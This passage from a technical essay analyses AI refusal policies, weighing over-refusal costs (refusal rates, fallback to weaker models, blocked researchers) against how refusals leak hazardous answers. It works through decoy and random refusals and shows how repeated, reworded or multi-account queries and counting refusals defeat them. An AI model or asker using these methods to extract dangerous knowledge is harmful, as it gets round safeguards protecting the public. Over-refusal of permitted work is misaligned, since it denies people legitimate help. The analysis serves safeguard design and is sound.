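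The operator also has to vet requests for exemptions without considering the hidden answers. Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. If staff judge only the applicant and the published science, their decision reveals nothing about the answers. But if they first check whether the project's questions have dangerous answers, a rejected applicant can learn something about those answers from the rejection.

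Verified access can leave out independent scientists, students and patients researching their own diseases, who may have good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only US organisations could use it. OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers.

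### Fallback

If a policy blocks a harmless question but sends it to a weaker model, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. That difference can be small on short exam questions. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, the combined score was 53%, still the highest yet recorded.

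The loss is probably larger on long projects. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, but 17.6% of those where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the second may have been harder.

Newer results also suggest that refusing harmless questions lowers performance only slightly on average, with the losses concentrated in a few specialities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model but stricter safeguards. On a test of scientific computing, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. The difference is well below the standard error of about 4 points that Anthropic gave for the same test in September. But for protein design, the company gives a score of 85.1% for Mythos and none for Fable, whose predecessors sent molecular design requests to a weaker model.

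Counting blocks can also underestimate the harm from fallback. According to Anthropic, after an automatic switch in Fable 5 or 5.1, the user stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless she switches back. Even then, the original question remains in the conversation and may trigger another switch. One mistaken block early in a long task can therefore leave her with the weaker model for hours of harmless work, while the operator's records may show a single fallback.

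## Refusing some questions at random

Refusing a whole class of questions hides the dangerous answers but also withholds all the harmless ones. A designer might therefore refuse only some of the harmless questions, chosen at random, so that a single refusal is weaker evidence that the answer is dangerous. There are two ways to do this. With decoy refusals, the system refuses every question whose answer is dangerous and a random share of the others. With a blind coin, the system decides whether to refuse by a random toss independent of the answer, so it sometimes gives a dangerous answer.

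### Decoy refusals

In the earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 candidate methods are dangerous. The system refuses all questions about those 100 and refuses each question about a harmless method with probability r.

| r | Harmless methods refused | All refusals | Probability of danger after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 38 | 138 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 380 | 480 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 1,050 | 10% |
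| 1 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 5% |

The system refuses every dangerous method, so the last column is the share of methods that are dangerous divided by the share that the system refuses. To halve the probability, the system has to refuse twice as many questions. The probability returns to 5% only at r = 1, when the system refuses the whole class.

Decoys also don't stop answers from revealing information. The system never answers a question about a dangerous method, so any answer shows that the method is harmless. At r = 0.5, someone who asks about each of the 2,000 methods once can rule out 950 of them, and the remaining 1,050 include all 100 dangerous ones.

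The protection disappears if the system makes a fresh toss each time a question is repeated, because each new refusal multiplies the odds that the method is dangerous by 1/r. At r = 0.5, five refusals in a row multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability from 5% to 63%. Ten raise it to 98%. Someone who asks about each method until she gets an answer or five refusals will need about 4,200 questions and will be left with about 160 candidates, including all the dangerous ones.

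### Keeping the toss fixed

The remedy is to toss once for each question and reuse the result. The system doesn't have to store each result, because it can recalculate the toss from the question and a secret key. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes a database system that adds random noise to its replies in a similar way. The database uses the conditions in a query as a starting value for its random number generator, so the same condition always gets the same noise.

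The key must stay secret because anyone who had it could calculate the tosses and tell which refusals are decoys. It must also be the same for all users, or they could compare results to identify the decoys. Using a new key for each new model would produce new tosses.

Paraphrases are the main difficulty. "Does M produce H?" and "Is H one of the results of M?" need the same toss. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version of the database system, reports that handling the same query written in different forms took considerable effort in earlier versions. The later version restricts the query language so that users can't reword a query. Even then, users can find different conditions that happen to select the same people, and about 25 such queries would average out one of the two layers of noise.

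A chat assistant can't limit how people word their questions, so it would need a program that reduces each question to a standard form, such as the name of the method and the result, before deciding at random whether to refuse it. If that program treated five wordings of one question as five different questions, the asker would get five separate chances at an answer.

Language models also refuse some questions at random without being designed to, because they choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different outcomes on different runs, such as a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. Even at temperature zero, outcomes varied for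 5% to 12% of the prompts, although some of those differences came from the automated judge.

This accidental randomness depends on the prompt. Refusals were more consistent for prompts with obviously harmful words and much less consistent for requests about copyrighted text. If a model's tendency to refuse also varied with the hidden answer, an asker could discover this by repeating her question.

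*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests a way to preserve refusals when a model samples its words at random. On one set of prompts that Qwen2.5-7B should refuse, random sampling lowered the refusal rate from 75.6% to 73.2%, and the method restored it to 75.6%. Matching rates don't show that each prompt got the same decision every time, as a fixed toss requires.

### The bank robber's 2%

The *Glomarization FAQ* suggests decoy refusals, made when there is nothing to hide, as a less demanding alternative to always refusing to confirm or deny. Its writer says that if he spent 1% of his days robbing banks, he could hide it by refusing to answer "just 2% of the time, or 10% if I want to be extra safe."

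If he refuses on 2% of days in total, half of his refusals fall on days with a robbery, so a refusal raises the probability of a robbery from 1% to 50% and hides very little. If he refuses on 10% of days, a refusal raises the probability to 10%. To keep it down to 2%, he would have to refuse on half of all days.

The police are also likely to ask because somebody has just robbed a bank. If other evidence had already put the chance that he did it at 10%, a refusal would raise this to 92% under the 2% rule and 55% under the 10% rule. If they ask twice about the same day, he has to remember his first answer and repeat it, because under the 2% rule a second refusal based on fresh tosses would raise the original 50% to 99%.

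The writer admits another drawback: people can count his refusals to get an upper limit on how often he has something to hide. An operator who uses decoys has the same problem with whole groups of methods. In the earlier example, 20% of the methods in family F were dangerous, compared with 1.25% of the rest. At r = 0.5, the system would refuse 60% of questions about F and about 51% of the others. If the danger of F weren't already public, anyone who counted the refusals could discover it.

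### Surveys and differential privacy

Statisticians developed random replies to make this kind of group estimate. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed a way to survey people about things they would rather not admit. Each person spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to "A", the sensitive group, with probability p and otherwise to "B", and the person says only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer can't tell from a "yes" which group someone belongs to, but can estimate the size of each group from many replies.

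If p is 1/2, the interviewer learns nothing from the replies, and if p is 1, the interviewer is in effect asking directly. Between these values, privacy requires a larger survey. Warner calculates that if half of the population is in group A and p is 3/4, the survey needs about 400 people to be as precise as 100 truthful direct answers.

*An Improved Randomized Response Strategy* (Mangat, 1994) changed the rule so that everyone with the sensitive trait says "yes" and only the others use the spinner. This has the same structure as decoy refusals, with "yes" in place of a refusal. If 5% of people have the trait and p is 1/2, then 52.5% say "yes" and about 10% of those have the trait, as in the table. Anyone who says "no" certainly doesn't have it. Mangat assumes they won't mind revealing this, which is reasonable for a survey. But with hazardous methods, each "no" shortens the list for someone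 looking for the dangerous ones.

Differential privacy, now the main mathematical standard for protecting personal data, limits how much any reply can reveal. Changing one person's record may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) applies this to a survey in which two coin flips decide whether a person tells the truth, so 75% of replies are true. A given reply is then three times as likely from someone for whom it is true as from someone for whom it is false, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1.

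Erlingsson and colleagues point out that this protection fails if the same person answers the survey repeatedly with new coin flips each time. If someone says "yes" 75 times out of 100, the chance that the true answer is "no" is around 1 in 10^24. In their system, which Google used in its Chrome browser, each user's software therefore generates one noisy answer and permanently reuses it in place of the true one. This protects the user fully only if the true value doesn't change.

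### The limits of decoys

Decoy refusals can't meet the ordinary definition of differential privacy, which limits the ratio between the probabilities of answering about a harmless method and about a dangerous one. The system sometimes answers about harmless methods and never about dangerous ones, so that ratio is unbounded. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) defines a weaker standard that limits only what people can learn about the sensitive records.

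Doudalis and colleagues give the example of a building where sensors track people, but who is in the smokers' lounge is kept secret. If Alice searches for Bob and gets no result, she knows where he is. To prevent this, they withhold every sensitive record and release each of the others with probability 1 − e^−ε. In the notation above, r is e^−ε, and a record's absence multiplies the odds that it is sensitive by at most e^ε.

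| ε | Non-sensitive records released | Probability that a missing record is sensitive, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 5.5% |

The guarantee also requires that the asker knows of no connection between the records, which often won't be true of hazardous methods. Suppose she knows that exactly one of 20 candidates is dangerous, and that r is 0.5. Under the guarantee, a refusal should raise the probability that a candidate is dangerous from 5% to at most 9.5%. But if she asks about all 20, there is an even chance that the system will refuse ten or fewer, and each of those has at least a 10% chance of being the dangerous one. If it refuses only four, each has a 25% chance.

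Fixed tosses don't help here, because each candidate has its own toss. They also don't help if the asker knows that five related methods are either all dangerous or all harmless. One refusal for each method would raise the probability that they are dangerous from 5% to 63%, just as five refusals for one method would if each came from a fresh toss.

### The blind coin

A blind coin avoids these problems because its refusals are answer-independent. The table compares it with decoys for the 2,000 candidates.

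| Policy | Harmless answers given | Dangerous answers given | Probability of danger after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, r = 0.5 | 950 | 0 | 10% |
| Blind coin, answers half | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Blind coin, answers 5% | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Refuse the whole class | 0 | 0 | 5% |

Random replies in a survey protect people because nobody can rely on any one of them. Random refusal that ignores the hidden answer produces either no answer or the true one, and the true one has no protection. Randomness also suits statistics better than single facts, because a question about one method has no group to average over. In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, Denning proposed calculating averages from random samples of the requested records, and found that the relative error shrinks as the group gets larger.

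Refusing at random, regardless of the hidden answer, is also hard to justify by its benefits and harms. With the earlier values of 1 unit of benefit for a harmless answer and 50 units of harm for a dangerous one, answering all 2,000 questions produces 1,900 units of benefit and 5,000 of harm. Answering a random 5% produces, on average, 95 units of benefit and 250 of harm. Random refusal reduces both in the same proportion, so if refusing the whole class is better than answering it, it is also better than answering a random share.

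The exception is when an asker needs several answers to do harm. Suppose she needs all ten steps of a procedure and the system answers half of all questions at random. If the system makes one decision per step and rewording the question can't change it, her chance of getting all ten is about 0.1%, while other users still get half of their answers. If rewording gets her two independent decisions per step, her chance rises to about 6%, and with five it is 73%.

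### Setting the coin by how much a reply could leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a blind coin whose bias depends on how much the model's replies could reveal. Because an asker can combine the answers to several innocent-looking questions, they measure the change in her beliefs instead of judging each reply separately. If she gives the correct dangerous answer probability p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

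p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm alone would score a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%. Multiplying by p₁, with natural logarithms, gives the first rise a score of 0.02 and the second 1.98. The measure counts only belief in dangerous answers, so persuading the asker that M is harmless doesn't count as leakage.

The operator chooses an allowance, ε, for the average leakage per exchange. This ε is an amount of leakage, not the ratio used in differential privacy. The system then gives the model's reply with probability

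t = min(ε / worst-case leakage, 1),

where the worst case is the largest average leakage that any question could cause without protection. Otherwise the system sends a safe reply, such as an empty message. A safe reply leaks nothing, so the average leakage is at most t times the worst case, which is ε. Glukhov and colleagues say that Mangat's survey inspired this mechanism, but their coin ignores the answer, whereas in Mangat's survey only people without the trait use the spinner.

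With an allowance of 0.1 and a worst case of 2, the system releases 5% of replies. The limit applies only to the average. An asker learns nothing from 19 attempts in 20 and gets the whole reply on the other. With independent tosses, 20 attempts give her a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one release. Reusing the same toss whenever a question is repeated would keep her chance at 5% for that question, but not for 20 different questions that each lead to the same answer.

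Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on the leakage from k exchanges, which is k × ε plus a term for how much the replies depend on each other. For 20 exchanges, the first term is 20 × 0.1 = 2, as much as the worst single reply could leak without protection. To keep the first term at 0.1 across all 20 exchanges, the system could release only 0.25% of replies.

The proof of this theorem seems to have a gap, because one step sums over all answers while the measure covers only the dangerous ones. Suppose two yes-or-no replies always agree if M is harmless and are independent if M is dangerous, with "yes" and "no" equally likely in both cases. Neither reply reveals anything by itself, and the dependence term is zero because it counts only dangerous answers. The theorem therefore lets the operator set the limit as close to zero as they like. But if the two replies disagree, M must be dangerous.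 For someone who starts with a 5% probability that M is dangerous, the average leakage from the pair is about 0.06. Counting dependence under harmless answers too would cover this example.

The loss to users is easier to calculate. If safe replies are useless to them, a system that releases 5% of its replies is 5% as useful as before. Another theorem covers every mechanism that stays within the allowance, random or not. It implies that a legitimate researcher who asks the same question as a malicious user can learn hardly more than ε from a reply, except for evidence that favours harmless answers.

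### Estimating the worst case

The theorems assume that the operator can list the dangerous questions and their dangerous answers, describe what askers might already believe, and limit the number of exchanges. Even limiting exchanges may not be possible in a public chat service, because an asker can open new accounts.

The worst case also depends on the probability that the asker first gave the answer. Becoming certain of an answer leaks 3.0 if she first gave it a 5% chance, and 13.8 if she gave it a one-in-a-million chance. Without a lower limit on that probability, the leak has no maximum.

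Experiments can only set a lower bound on the worst-case leakage. Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage on 99 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, using a model protected by ordinary filters. They didn't test the random mechanism. The average leakage ranged from 0.16 to 0.95, depending on the subject, the method of attack and the attacker's own model. If an operator took 0.95 as the worst case but the true value was 2, an allowance of 0.1 would give a release probability of about 10.5%, and the average leakage could reach 0.21.

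The operator also has to calculate t from one worst case for the whole class, because calculating it separately for each question from its true answer would make the refusals depend on the answers again.

### Later mechanisms

Later work has mostly been about protecting data or secrets in a model's context. No published experiment appears to have tested decoys or a blind coin on a language model's refusals. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* concludes that alignment training and output filters aren't enough to protect such secrets and that text generation may need information-theoretic guarantees, but it doesn't say that random refusal would provide them.

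*TRAP* (2026) argues that instructions and training can lower the probability that a model reveals private text but can't make it zero, so with enough attempts a leak becomes almost certain. For example, a probability of one in a thousand per attempt would give a 63% chance of at least one leak in a thousand attempts. The proof assumes that the model chooses from its full vocabulary every time, so it doesn't cover systems that discard unlikely words first. Where the proof applies, the model is already doing something like refusing at random, without regard to the hidden answer.

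*Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) compares randomized response with quantization, which replaces exact values with coarser ones, for published data. In the settings studied, quantization gave a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Something similar may be true of refusals. With decoys at r = 0.2, the system refuses 480 questions, and a refusal raises the probability of danger from 5% to 21%. A public rule against answering questions about family F refuses only 400, and its refusals reveal nothing new, but it gives 20 dangerous answers that the decoy system would withhold.
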